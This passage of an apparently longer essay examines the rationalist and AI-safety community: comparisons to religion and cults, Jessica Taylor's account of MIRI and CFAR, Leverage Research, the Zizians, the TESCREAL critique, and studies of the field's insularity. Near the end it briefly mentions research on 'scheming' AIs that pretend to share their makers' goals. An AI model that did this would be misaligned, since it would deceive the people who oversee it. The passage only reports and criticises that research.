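The community most resembled a religion in how important members thought their own time was. In December 2010 Roko, who had returned to the site, calculated how much would be lost by delaying work on AI safety. He assumed that the chance of a good Singularity would fall steadily to zero over a hundred years and that the fate of 80 billion galaxies depended on it. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay would lose 25 galaxies. One reader reported a wave of chills. Another called it "a rather exaggerated sense of importance", and a third pointed out that only about 4 per cent of the observable universe was reachable, which would cut the loss to about one galaxy a second.

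### Whether the resemblance matters

The usual reply is that a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. Utilitarian observed that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for the same reasons, but only the antibiotics work. Warnings about nuclear war also resemble religious prophecies, with fire from the sky and a few survivors. To find out whether AGI will kill everyone, people have to examine the arguments about AGI, even if those arguments sound religious.

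This is right, but a careful critic can make the more modest argument that if people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, the number of clever people who believe one is weaker evidence for it than it would otherwise be. A member made much the same point in the December 2010 discussion, calling the end of the world probably the most often repeated failed prediction in history. That record is less damning than it sounds, because if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. It is still a good reason to demand more than a compelling story, as Kruel had done that summer.

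Members also replied that believers wait for God to act, whereas they were trying to change the outcome themselves. In the same discussion, the critic mocked the idea that heroic messiahs would arrive and transport everyone to heaven. Another member answered that the critic was already talking to the messiahs, who were "decidedly amateurish" and failing to accomplish anything significant. Many religious movements have also worked hard to bring about the end they expected, so activity alone does not set the community apart. A more important difference is that members thought they might fail, and that nobody would save them if they did.

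### Whether it was a cult

A commenter on Carrico's blog cited *The Guru Papers*, a book about authoritarian leaders, which defines a cult as a group whose leader is "unchallengeable and considered infallible". The Singularity community did not fit that definition, because its members argued over the basilisk ban and gave Karnofsky's criticism of the institute one of the site's highest scores.

The British journalist Tom Chivers tested the same thing in person for *The AI Does Not Hate You*, his 2019 book about the rationalists. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised it as almost the only outsider's account that asked whether the rationalists' ideas were true instead of how strange or offensive they were. According to Aaronson, Chivers constantly raised objections that would have refuted the rationalists' views if correct, and the rationalists enjoyed it. This counts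 against the idea that they are a closed sect, though people who agree to meet a journalist may be more open than those who don't. Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, by Skype.

Aaronson had long kept his distance because of what he called the rationalists' "cultier aspects". He drew closer partly because AI was advancing quickly and safety researchers had begun to publish work he found interesting. He was also influenced by the friends who stood by him when other bloggers attacked him over a comment about feminism. One of his readers thought their loyalty was a fine reason to join a social club but not an intellectual movement. Aaronson still did not know whether the danger from AI was real, so he evidently did not have to accept the community's central belief to feel welcome.

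The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed a fuller test for cults in 1981. He looked for a leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and the exploitation of members by those at the top. Arguments on a public forum are fairly good evidence of whether members worship a leader, but coercion and exploitation mostly happen in private. In the December 2010 discussion, a member who knew the institute well said he had seen some fanaticism there but no deliberate manipulation. He thought the cause attracted people already inclined to follow an argument to extreme conclusions.

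In a 2025 New York Times article about a violent breakaway group, Anna Salamon, the longtime head of the Center for Applied Rationality, said that expecting AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her worry applies even if the expectation is correct, because people who believed that everything was at stake would still find it hard to justify time off, ordinary friendships or patience with anyone who disagreed.

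## What former members said about life around the institute

Jessica Taylor turned down a job at Google to work at MIRI, where she did research from 2015 to 2017. At first she found the mathematics fun, and she made many of her friends through the community. She had heard people call MIRI a cult but saw nothing wrong with unusual beliefs if they were reasonable. In October 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a much darker account of how her time there ended (Taylor, 2021). Former colleagues, friends and strangers argued about it on LessWrong for months.

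### Secrecy and fear at MIRI

Taylor dates the change to 2017. At a conference early that year, another guest remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around, because a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. According to Taylor, the leaders of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) also came to expect it sooner, and MIRI became very secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project would have to admit having one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

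Taylor doubted that AGI was so close, and says people tried hard to change her mind. One member of the community told her that she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that an open discussion among rationalists would make it come sooner.

In October 2017 she had a psychotic break. She had been taking psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She came to believe that she was evil and had destroyed large parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She later asked whether this was surprising, when people had encouraged her for more than a year to consider that a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric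 institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

Taylor did not claim that MIRI was uniquely bad. She thought ordinary companies often damaged their employees' mental health too. She also thought it was more important to say what had happened in a group than to call it a "cult". She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

### The comparison with Leverage Research

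Taylor was responding to Zoe Curzi, who had just published an account of her years at Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Geoff Anders had founded in 2011. Larissa, who later worked there, described the early Leverage as essentially a small community that studied the social sciences, experimented with ways of doing early research and ran occasional projects to improve the world.

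In the passages Taylor quotes, Curzi writes that the plan for saving the world depended on young recruits turning themselves into Elon Musks. One method was "debugging", in which one person helps another find and remove psychological obstacles. Trainers debugged people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. A supervisor privately told Curzi that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. After she left, it took her years to trust her own judgement again.

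Ozy Brennan, a writer and a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with Leverage and similar groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), an essay in *Asterisk*. Brennan describes how Leverage developed "Connection Theory", a theory meant to explain how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together. In one exercise, people resolved to tell the truth and then announced what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might announce that they did not love that person, and then end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, researchers turned to bodywork and other alternative practices, and began to suspect that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually the organisation split into factions that fought one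 another with occult rituals.

Taylor thought most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She had once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he had said yes. She also thought Leverage had handled strange beliefs better, because its members could discuss them fairly openly, whereas people around MIRI and CFAR who took such ideas seriously risked being called crazy. This is the least convincing part of her comparison, because by Brennan's account, years of open discussion at Leverage made the demons seem more real.

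Several people who knew these organisations thought Leverage was much worse. One, who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR, wrote that the harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind. Leverage's former members disagreed about their time there. One remembered kind people and the best intellectual environment of their life, and said the worst part was the hostility of outsiders, including hate mail. Anders told Curzi that he was truly sorry and had got "way too stuck in theoryland".

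### Scott Alexander's explanation

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought Taylor had left out the main cause of the breakdowns. In a comment below Taylor's post, he wrote that she had belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, the institute's former president. Vassar, he wrote, had come to regard MIRI and CFAR as no less corrupt than the rest of society. Alexander alleged that this circle made people paranoid about the two organisations, persuaded them to take a lot of drugs and mostly treated borderline psychosis as a success. He thought most or all of the people who became psychotic had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, a breakaway group. He admitted he did not have hard evidence for every point.

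Vassar denied this. After they talked, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that a group of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community. Vassar had influenced some of the people there, but he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others spread.

Taylor replied that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). An infohazard is information that does harm when people learn it, and she argued that MIRI had used the idea to stop people from talking. She had taken psychedelics and begun to doubt her colleagues before she spoke much with Vassar, and it was a relief to discuss those doubts with him. Her friends had consulted him before they sent her to hospital, which did not fit the claim that he discouraged treatment. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew Vassar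 well said he was not the main cause. At least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with him or the Zizians. Taylor guessed, though she was very uncertain, that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, her boss at MIRI, had each contributed more than Vassar, but she thought the situation mattered more than any individual.

The two explanations are compatible. A person under great strain at work may be more receptive to a friend who says the workplace is corrupt, and drugs and lost sleep can make matters worse. There were too few cases to separate these causes. Alexander knew a lot about psychosis in general, but he relied partly on rumour and on what Taylor had written. Taylor knew what she had been thinking before she fell ill, but this does not show that those thoughts caused the illness.

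LessWrong's voters preferred Alexander's version. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before he commented. By the time she replied, her post had fallen to 61 and his comment had reached 382. He had added important information, but his explanation was also more comfortable for supporters of MIRI and CFAR because it shifted most of the blame to one of their critics.

The second post was weaker in places than the first. Taylor noticed that people said little about the circumstances of two suicides in the wider community, and she took this as strong evidence of a cover-up. A reader who went through the post in detail objected that people generally dislike discussing suicide, and that she often presented her inferences as events. The objection is fair, but it applies much less to her reports of rules and conversations, which other people could confirm or dispute.

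### Answers from MIRI and CFAR

Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood him. She had quoted him as saying that "we" must use advanced AI to design nanotechnology and create a digital copy of a human mind. He said that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI, and that this was his best concrete idea at the time, though he did not have much confidence in it. He remembered regular miscommunications of this kind. Taylor thanked him and updated her post to link to his comment.

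Taylor made other corrections too. Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, told her that becoming like Elon Musk had been some people's plan, but that CFAR had usually accepted people who did not change themselves. Taylor added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject the argument that she had no business disagreeing with him.

A more serious disagreement concerned AGI itself. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed and that she could work out how to fit them together. She says he would not give her any hints because that would be dangerous. She took him to be implying that MIRI already knew how to build it. Soares replied that he had not meant that the pieces were likely to exist, and had not thought either of them would probably come up with a working design. Both may be remembering honestly, but Taylor was not supposed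 to discuss such things with her colleagues, so she could not easily have found out if she had misunderstood him.

A former insider who posted as PhoenixFriend made further allegations about CFAR, and Duncan Sabien, who worked there from October 2015 to October 2018, answered them one by one. He confirmed that staff had to take part in "circling", a group exercise that often left people emotionally exposed. He had boycotted it for several months before being told it was part of his job. He also found it believable that junior employees had trouble keeping their minds private. But he had seen no sign that drug use was common among the leaders, and his friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he worked at CFAR. He thought the allegation that leaders used stories and myths to blame employees was outright false.

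Sabien acknowledged that he might have missed things because he had been fairly senior and was socially oblivious. Another member pointed out that people tend to hide conduct from those they expect to disapprove. His denials are therefore good evidence that these practices were not universal, but weaker evidence that they never happened.

Salamon's reply was the most damaging to CFAR. She wrote that she had manipulated her staff by telling them stories about how the world "would be more saved" if they did one thing or another. She chose different stories for different people and withheld information to keep control, though she said she had not told them anything she believed to be false. She also said nobody had embezzled money, and she guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age. Her admission of manipulation deserves more weight than most of the testimony,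 because she was describing her own conduct and had reason to play it down.

### Extreme stakes and extreme demands

The belief that everything is at stake can make almost any demand seem reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that her work will save eight billion people. That comes to 8,000 lives on average, and a night's sleep, a friendship or a better salary would seem small by comparison. Karnofsky's warning about rough estimates applies here, since she has no good way of knowing whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion.

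Brennan's interviewees described the same reasoning on a smaller scale at Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that they should therefore spend whatever time, money and emotional energy it took to cure him. People accused him of violating members' sexual boundaries and coercing them into taking drugs. One interviewee thought his cynicism had done more harm than either, because he taught members to look for a selfish motive behind everything anyone did.

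Brennan observes that people who expect AGI to soon cause human extinction find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, yet few of them have the skills to work on AI safety. Some who lack those skills attach themselves to any project that might help. Those who blame their depression or procrastination for their failure to prevent extinction will try nearly anything to fix these problems, including ten-hour conversations about their feelings.

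The same belief helped one of Brennan's interviewees a lot. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, found a job, and now gives money to charities that work on AI safety and global health. But he said nobody could keep up that motivation forever.

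### Work, home and friends in one network

Researchers at Leverage lived and socialised together and dated one another. Brennan reports that the organisation provided meals and transport, handled their mail and looked after them when debugging led to a crisis. Most of these arrangements were kind or saved money, but they meant a researcher who quarrelled with Leverage could lose a job, a home, a therapist and a partner at once. Some of those who left found it hard to cope on their own.

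MIRI and CFAR controlled much less of their employees' lives. Still, Taylor socialized mostly within the community, and much of that time went to psychological self-improvement. PhoenixFriend described CFAR parties where guests could not tell whether they were enjoying themselves, being interviewed for a job or standing trial. Sabien had not felt this but found it plausible, because CFAR blurred the line between workshops and the parties that followed them.

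One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew members of many such groups, thought that people's experiences depended largely on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Many members of the worst groups did not feel that secure. Some were mentally ill or could barely afford a place to sleep. A disproportionate number were transgender, and Brennan notes that families often cut transgender people off. The wider community sometimes made leaving harder without meaning to. Leverage's researchers had to defend their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer parties.

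### Status and intelligence

The community prized clear thinking, so a reputation for it gave people power over others. Taylor noticed this in debugging, where a senior person could call a junior one defensive but would not accept the same remark in return. Ordinary therapy is just as unequal, but therapists are not supposed to treat their friends or employees. Taylor had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with discussions of internal conflicts that could end with somebody leaving the organisation.

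PhoenixFriend said there was strong pressure at CFAR to defer to Salamon because people thought so highly of her critical thinking. Sabien agreed that an idea's success there depended on whether she found it interesting, but said he had often seen her try to stop people from relying on her first reaction. He thought nobody had planned the deference, and that it happened because people were free to follow whoever they admired.

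Distrust of ordinary experts may have made the problem worse. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Someone who concludes that professors and doctors are often wrong, but cannot do better alone, may look for a person who seems right about everything. Yudkowsky was the obvious candidate, but Brennan says he has shown little interest in leading a cult. He has kept his distance from efforts to organise the community and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

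### Acting on ideas

Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning they work out what follows from a belief and act on it. This habit helped many rationalists prepare early for COVID-19. It is riskier when the belief is wrong. Most people who hold a strange theory come to little harm because they do little about it.

Taylor's research at MIRI included decision theory. While she was ill, she had paranoid fantasies about a MIRI executive assassinating her, and she worked through what different decision theories would recommend to someone threatened with a gun. She would have bet heavily against such an attack, and called the fantasy a cognitive error.

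Brennan notes that many academics treat a cult's beliefs as secondary and blame the harm on isolation, lost sleep and manipulation. Most of the interviewees insisted that in their groups the beliefs were the main cause. But Brennan's evidence suggests that beliefs were not enough to cause the harm. Within one organisation, Leverage, a research group developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days debugging one another did badly. A group that has to ship a product soon finds out when it is wrong, but people can keep discussing a theory about a colleague's hidden motives without ever finding out that it is wrong.

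Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to be suspicious of long chains of reasoning, especially those that conclude that hurting someone is acceptable.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists nicknamed after a blogger known as Ziz. Brennan reported in August 2025 that they had been linked to six violent deaths. By then police had arrested one man over the killing of the main witness in a criminal case against several others.

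Ziz's group had broken with the community years earlier, and many leading rationalists in Berkeley had a low opinion of Ziz. In 2019 several masked members handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event. According to Taylor, the venue's managers called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. Someone at CFAR had called the police about the group before. Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had told the police the protesters had a gun, which they did not. She thought their way of protesting was needlessly risky, but the response made her more afraid to criticise the organisations herself.

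Brennan believes that the group's violence came from an obscure version of decision theory, in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate. Brennan also calls any account of the group's inner life speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. This makes the group the weakest of Brennan's cases, though it is by far the best known.

### Weighing the testimony

Most of these witnesses chose to come forward, and people with no complaints rarely write at length about a former employer. Others with worse stories may have stayed silent because they were ill, ashamed or afraid. Brennan's interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. They spoke frankly because they knew Brennan, but ten acquaintances are not a representative sample of the community.

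It is also hard to tell whether breakdowns were unusually common. PhoenixFriend counted at least four people who had worked "in some capacity" with MIRI or CFAR and had psychotic breaks. Sabien could not think of any among the people he had worked with closely, and wondered whether "in some capacity" covered something like the 500 people closest to the two organisations. Four people would be 0.8 per cent of a group of 500 but 10 per cent of a group of 40.

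Salamon later said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR's longer workshops, and that she knew of two who had a manic or psychotic episode during a workshop or soon afterwards. She knew of one other person who had an episode after signing up but before attending. These numbers give little reason to think the workshops were very dangerous, though she would not have heard about every case. They also don't measure the effects of spending years in the community, which is what Taylor was describing. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, but were dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Nobody has collected figures comparable to Salamon's for start-ups, graduate schools or meditation centres.

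Brennan sharply distinguishes the wider community, which they call "remarkably functional", from perhaps half a dozen small groups that went badly wrong. Taylor's testimony makes this distinction somewhat less clear, because MIRI and CFAR were central institutions and she recognised some of Leverage's habits in them. But neither organisation housed its staff as Leverage did, and CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time, dropping any technique that did not seem to help.

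The community published nearly all of this criticism on its own forum, where executives answered under their own names and Taylor publicly corrected her post. But it was slow to appear. Taylor waited four years because she was afraid, and says that much of the criticism people discussed in 2017 never appeared online because of concerns about public relations. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post by somebody who had friends there, collected facts that were well known in Leverage's circle but that nobody had gathered in one public place. Someone deciding in 2017 whether to join one of these organisations could have read thousands of posts and still learned very little about what it was like to work there.

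## What scholars and outside writers said about the community's structure

Taylor, Salamon and most of Brennan's interviewees described the community from the inside. Several outside scholars and journalists have also studied it, focusing mostly on how its members came to agree with one another.

Shazeda Ahmed first noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members often appeared at AI events. They seemed tightly clustered and somewhat removed from the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began putting large sums into their causes, and Ahmed told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what such a close-knit group would do with the money. She and four colleagues at Princeton published "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal First Monday in 2024. By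 then Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had gone bankrupt, but the community had kept growing.

### Four ways to build agreement

Ahmed and her colleagues call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to a notice from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) for a talk by Ahmed, they argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism have merged into one community. (Longtermists think that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.) Within this community, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The study covers four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

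*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography. The study describes practices but does not measure how many people hold a belief because of them, so it can show how agreement might form but not how much of the actual agreement formed that way.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the community's forums in her spare time. At each step she meets people who took the same step before her. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument about AGI, it convinces 100 of them, and only those 100 look for work in the field. A survey of the field will then find complete agreement without anyone lying or being silenced, although 900 of the 1,000 students rejected the argument.

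An average of forecasts can mislead when the forecasters share a source of error. When many people estimate the probability of an event, their average is often better than most of the individual estimates because their errors partly cancel out. If 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by only 2 points. But if half of the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as having read the same book, the average will typically be wrong by about 14 points. Asking 10,000 forecasters instead of 100 would hardly reduce that error, and the published average would look as precise as if the errors were independent.

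Research papers can create the same impression when their authors mostly read and cite one another, because a newcomer who follows the references will find a large literature written by a few people. Prize competitions bring in outsiders, but the funder chooses the question, so people who think the question is misguided have little to submit.

The best-known prize in the field is partly a counterexample to the charge of groupthink. In 2022 FTX's Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. According to Beckstead, who then worked there, one purpose was to expose those assumptions. A company called Good Judgment was to choose a panel of judges with outstanding prediction records. This is roughly what a funder worried about groupthink should do. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead told contestants that they would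 very probably not be paid.

Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching and thought of it as just another grant. When she presented the study at Princeton, Molly Crockett, in the audience, asked whether the community disclosed its funding as researchers paid by the tobacco industry have to. Ahmed answered that it was closer to the opposite, and that she had seen people on the forums suggest leaving out a project's connection with effective altruism. If this is common, an outsider counting the separate organisations that take the danger seriously may be counting one network several times.

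Somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they drew only three comments, far fewer than Kruel's questions had. One reader found the text hard to read and could not identify the main point. The person who had posted it replied that it was not their paper, and another comment suggested better formatting for abstracts. Members may have had little to say because the study did not claim that AGI was safe, so they had nothing to refute. The response was also consistent with the study's description of a community that paid little attention to outsiders.

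The four practices help explain how belief in the danger spread and why it can look more widely supported than it is. They would work much the same way if the belief were true. Epidemiologists also recruit students, run forecasts and award prizes, and people trust them mainly because their claims can be checked against actual outbreaks. In the interview Ahmed went further and advised policymakers against "giving into the manufactured urgency of AI safety". The notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a community sustained by urgency of its own making. The study of forums and prizes doesn't contain the argument about AI that she would need to show the urgency is unwarranted.

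### The TESCREAL thesis

The same issue of First Monday carried a much more hostile paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres. Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement the paper attacks and worked partly on AI safety. They argue that seven movements form a single "bundle", for which Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL.

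| Movement | Central idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, devoted to perpetual progress | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming and can bring about utopia | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
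| Rationalism | Learn to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to the far future | William MacAskill |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on money and projects, and historians' work on eugenics. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL bundle in the second wave and connect it to the first through transhumanism.

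Torres gives some of the evidence in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Julian Huxley, an important early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropians mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. After Torres found the email, Bostrom apologised for a racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom has also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself.

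This is strong evidence about Huxley and Bostrom, and a fair reason to ask how common such views were among their associates, but it has little bearing on whether AGI would kill people. Galton also devised the statistical measure of correlation, which is valid regardless of his other ideas. The extinction claim likewise doesn't depend on ranking people by intelligence, since the AI in Bostrom's paperclip story kills everybody.

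The evidence for shared people and money is better. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson were all on the Extropians list in the 1990s, and the same few donors later supported several of the movements. Gebru and Torres name eight present or former billionaires, including Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, and say they have together put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. However, Torres applies the word to anyone linked to more than one of the movements, so everyone it describes is an example of overlap by definition.

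Torres told Hendrix that without the seven ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. The origins of DeepMind and OpenAI give this claim some support, but the worry about machines taking control is older than any of the movements' organisations. Wiener already feared "the dominance of the machine" in the 1960 essay that Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes. Gebru and Torres are more careful in their paper, where they acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not subscribe to these ideologies and may not know how close their employers are to them.

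### Opposite policies under one label

Brennan replied in *Asterisk* with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. The article's main example is the contrast between Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delay will kill sick and hungry people whom AI could have saved. If one label covers both, knowing that somebody is a TESCREAList reveals almost nothing about what they want governments to do.

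Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions that would surprise most people. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would seem minor to a medieval peasant beside their shared belief in elections. Grouping them under one label can therefore help an outsider follow the argument. But Brennan objects when Torres treats these assumptions as one ideology and assumes that anyone who accepts one of the seven movements accepts the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

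Torres has an answer to the point about policy. They told Hendrix that even the most alarmed people want AGI eventually, because they hope it will bring immortality and the settlement of space, but think the world isn't ready for it yet. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". It is reasonable to group people by their hopes, but someone deciding whether to permit the next training run needs to know whether it is dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree almost completely about that.

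Torres's position on AGI is much closer to Yudkowsky's than the TESCREAL label suggests. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how Torres would enforce it without some threat of force. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can build AGI safely because engineers test a product against the tasks it is for, and a system meant to do everything has no list of tasks to test. MIRI gives a different reason but also concludes that companies cannot show AGI to be safe before they build it.

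Torres argues that longtermism can make almost any sacrifice of people alive now seem justified if trillions of future lives are at stake. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they concede that nobody in the movement was calling for violence or mass surveillance in 2021, and that they feared what true believers might later do with ideas from the academic literature. The fear is not absurd, but the case for worrying about AGI does not depend on longtermism. Brennan observes that most of the people who worry about AGI expect it within decades. Anyone who thinks it may kill eight billion people within their own lifetime has reason enough to object without considering future generations.

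The TESCREAL thesis therefore explains much about why certain people wanted AGI and described it in terms of paradise and doom. It does not weaken the argument that AGI would cause human extinction, because facts about Huxley or Andreessen have no bearing on whether an AI's goals would match its makers' intentions.

### Who writes papers with whom

Ahmed, Gebru and Torres describe an insular community but do not measure its insularity. Dani Roytburg and Miller measured something close to this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025). They studied how often researchers in AI safety work with researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use.

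Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms to find candidates, then used a language model to select the relevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They called a paper pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if only ethics terms, and mixed if both. They classified authors by adding up their papers. Then they drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. Excluding everyone with only one paper left 4,564 people in the network.

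| Measure | Result | If field made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations that stay within one field | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected by five links or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The 51 per cent follows from the sizes of the two groups, 1,233 safety specialists and 1,003 ethics specialists. For the other comparisons, Roytburg and Miller kept the network unchanged and randomly shuffled the labels many times.

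Specialists clearly prefer to collaborate within their own field. The finding about the best-connected authors is less impressive, because a few busy people hold most research networks together, and this one would look nearly as concentrated if the safety and ethics labels were meaningless. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stay within their own field. These figures fit the overall 83.1 per cent exactly if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, who were 2,328 of the 4,564 people, or 51 per cent. The overall figure therefore describes how specialists choose partners, but about half of the regular authors are not specialists. A single term from the other list was enough to make somebody mixed, though, so many of them may have had only a slight interest in the other subject.

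Ethics researchers are almost as separate as safety researchers, so the separation can't be unique to people who came from LessWrong. Many of the safety authors probably have no connection to LessWrong. The data exclude forum posts and papers that never went to a conference, where the community's most isolated members publish. Co-authorship also doesn't measure who reads whom, since two people can study each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

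In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm that affects society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

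Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject, and they defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, with discrimination as an example. A paper about a racist chatbot would therefore usually count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. They acknowledge that the definitions are their main design decision. The growth of safety research is harder to explain this way, and it matters to anyone who thinks that concern about extinction takes attention from present injustice. That complaint is about priorities, and it would be much weaker if the danger were real and near, so it cannot be evidence that the danger is imaginary.

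### A field that reviews itself

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that many safety researchers avoid ordinary academic publishing mainly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect AGI within a few years see little point in waiting, so many post their results on LessWrong or elsewhere online.

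David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Academic researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, keep rediscovering known methods. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires existing members' trust, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

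Friendships, romances and funding connect the same people. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The magazine discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The article is more credible because it criticises the network that pays for it, but one critical article does not show how freely people in the network can speak.

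Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AIs, which pretend to share their makers' goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to talk so badly that they read too much into their signs. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect AGI soon may over-interpret a chatbot's behaviour in the same way. This is the most useful criticism in the article because other researchers can act on it, for example by repeating an experiment and checking whether a more ordinary explanation fits.

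Inside the companies, the pressure may instead favor optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for publishing claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. The public may therefore get exaggerated alarm from the forums and exaggerated optimism from the companies, and nobody knows whether the two roughly balance.

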